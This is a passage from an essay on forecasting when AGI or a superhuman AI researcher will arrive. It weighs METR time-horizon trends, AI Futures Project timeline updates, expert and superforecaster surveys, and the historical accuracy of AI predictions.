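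Time horizons may be a hundred times shorter in real work than on benchmarks, close to the gap Naam found between benchmarks and OpenAI's own records. Closing that gap would take another 6.6 doublings, or 2.4 to 3.6 years, so even a very large error in the level of an exponential trend moves the date by only a few years. An error in the growth rate matters much more, and nobody has measured that rate well for messy work.

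The measure has other weaknesses. METR puts the usual uncertainty at a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. It has few tasks left that the best models fail, so the measure is becoming less precise, which makes it harder for forecasters to tell whether the trend is holding. The same method gives similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. In early 2026 METR put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

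### Forecasts based on AI research itself

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons much as Cotra used brains. The group estimated how much effective compute would produce a horizon long enough to automate coding, and then when companies would have that much. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, a member who argued from the history of flight, moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

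By August the group had doubts about the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and doubling it to 1 would make them twice as fast as they are without AI.

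*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which METR, given unusual access to Anthropic, looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

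Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Provided companies don't deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than human-level intelligence, before 2028.

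Their simple extrapolations of recent trends put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also updated their older model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026, and the median date in those was February 2027. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. A result this unlikely should raise some doubt about the measurement as well as the model.

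Lorica reports that the estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution would be only about 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so AI may speed up open-ended research less. Outsiders can't check most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

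None of these methods uses the age of life, the size of the genome or the history of older technologies. In effect, the forecasters give more weight to a few years of data about AI than to those precedents.

### What larger groups expect

Other forecasts are nearly as early. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated in October that AGI was two to three years away.

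Large panels give later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

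Since the 2050 figure assumes that AGI comes this century, the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 80% × 50%, or 40%. They therefore consider AGI more likely than not by a date between 2050 and 2065.

The panel also forecast METR's measure, and its forecasts show how little weight many experts put on the trend. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Extended from 3.1 hours in May, the trend would reach eight hours in November 2026 at the faster rate, or February 2027 at the slower. The experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or answered without extending the trend.

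This survey uses historical precedents to measure AI's impact. The institute asked experts how AI will compare with past technologies by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans.

Surveys of AI researchers go back further. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collects several later results, and the table combines these with the newer forecasts.

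| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines outperform people at all tasks | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 24 |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | January 2022 | First general AI system announced | 2055 | 33 |
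| Users of Metaculus | June 2025 | First general AI system announced | 2033 | 8 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 1 |

The surveys of researchers deserve less trust than their size suggests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median date was more than 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so these are nearly the same event and should have similar dates. People who choose to work in AI may also be unusually optimistic about it.

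### Those who expect a longer wait

Erdil doesn't expect rapid American economic growth until the late 2050s, partly because AI is weak at acting independently and at tasks that depend on context. Another of his arguments for multi-decade timelines is that automating researchers would not speed up AI very much, because research also needs a lot of computation for experiments.

The point about independence is much weaker now that AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The point about experiments could still prove right. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Erdil's forecast covers a much longer period. His point about context still holds, since the best models recently failed Epoch AI's tests on its own office work. Nothing has yet contradicted his growth forecast either, because AI has had little measurable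 effect on the economy as a whole.

In October 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum went much further and put the chance of AGI within seven years far below 0.1%. It defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, and needs no more examples to learn than they do.

A probability as low as 0.1% needs strong evidence. At Davidson's central rate, the chance of AGI in those seven years was 7/375, or 1.9%. To lower it that far, the writer needed evidence that was 19 times as likely to appear if AGI was far off as if it was near.

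Some of the post's evidence was out of date within a year. The writer pointed out that language models had never produced a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, and didn't expect them to improve quickly as agents. The models have since done both. The post also cited a METR experiment in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. That result may have been right for those programmers and tools, but METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that AI speeds programmers up.

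Other reasons for giving AI's progress less weight have held up better. Benchmarks mostly test work that a program can grade, which excludes most human work. Machines also still need far more examples than people do to learn. This matters a great deal under the writer's definition of human-level intelligence, but much less under one based only on performance.

The writer thought language models would not lead to AGI, and that even a better approach found soon would almost certainly take more than seven years to mature. A commenter answered that in 2018 language models of this kind were little more than an idea in a paper or two, and that seven years later they were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have seemed absurd in 2018. The writer replied that they still weren't AGI. That is a fair reply to someone who says a new method will reach AGI in seven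 years, but justifying a probability below 0.1% requires showing that it almost certainly won't.

### How well people have predicted AI

Early researchers were far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists some famous examples. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth project, predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". The archive lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

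In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. If people in 1970 and in 2000 both expected human-level AI in about twenty years, their dates probably depended more on how people make predictions than on facts about AI.

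Recently, by contrast, Metaculus users brought their forecast date forward by 22 years in less than three and a half years. This shows that they had missed something earlier, though it doesn't prove that the new date is right. A good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so a long run of changes in one direction is a sign that forecasters keep reacting too little to new evidence.

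Short-term forecasts show the same bias. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions, including Todd's own, with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

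He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same error on three older benchmarks. The forecasters whom Epoch AI scored on AI research benchmarks for 2025 did well, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Predicting the next year correctly is some evidence of good judgement, but a forecaster can do that by extending a trend and still be wrong about where the trend leads.

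Some forecasts have also been too optimistic. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September had come true. The failures include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025. The ledger covers the most publicized claims, which are probably less accurate than average. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

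In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a milder case. He had thought that AI might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but it didn't. By May 2026 a model had an 80% horizon of over three hours, which probably corresponds to a 50% horizon well over eight hours. The progress he had considered possible therefore came less than a year late.

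In recent years, people have tended to predict AI progress too late on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and too early on whole jobs. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do a whole job, though its results would be easier to check than a radiologist's. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date for one could easily be a few years too early, even if the trends behind it continue.
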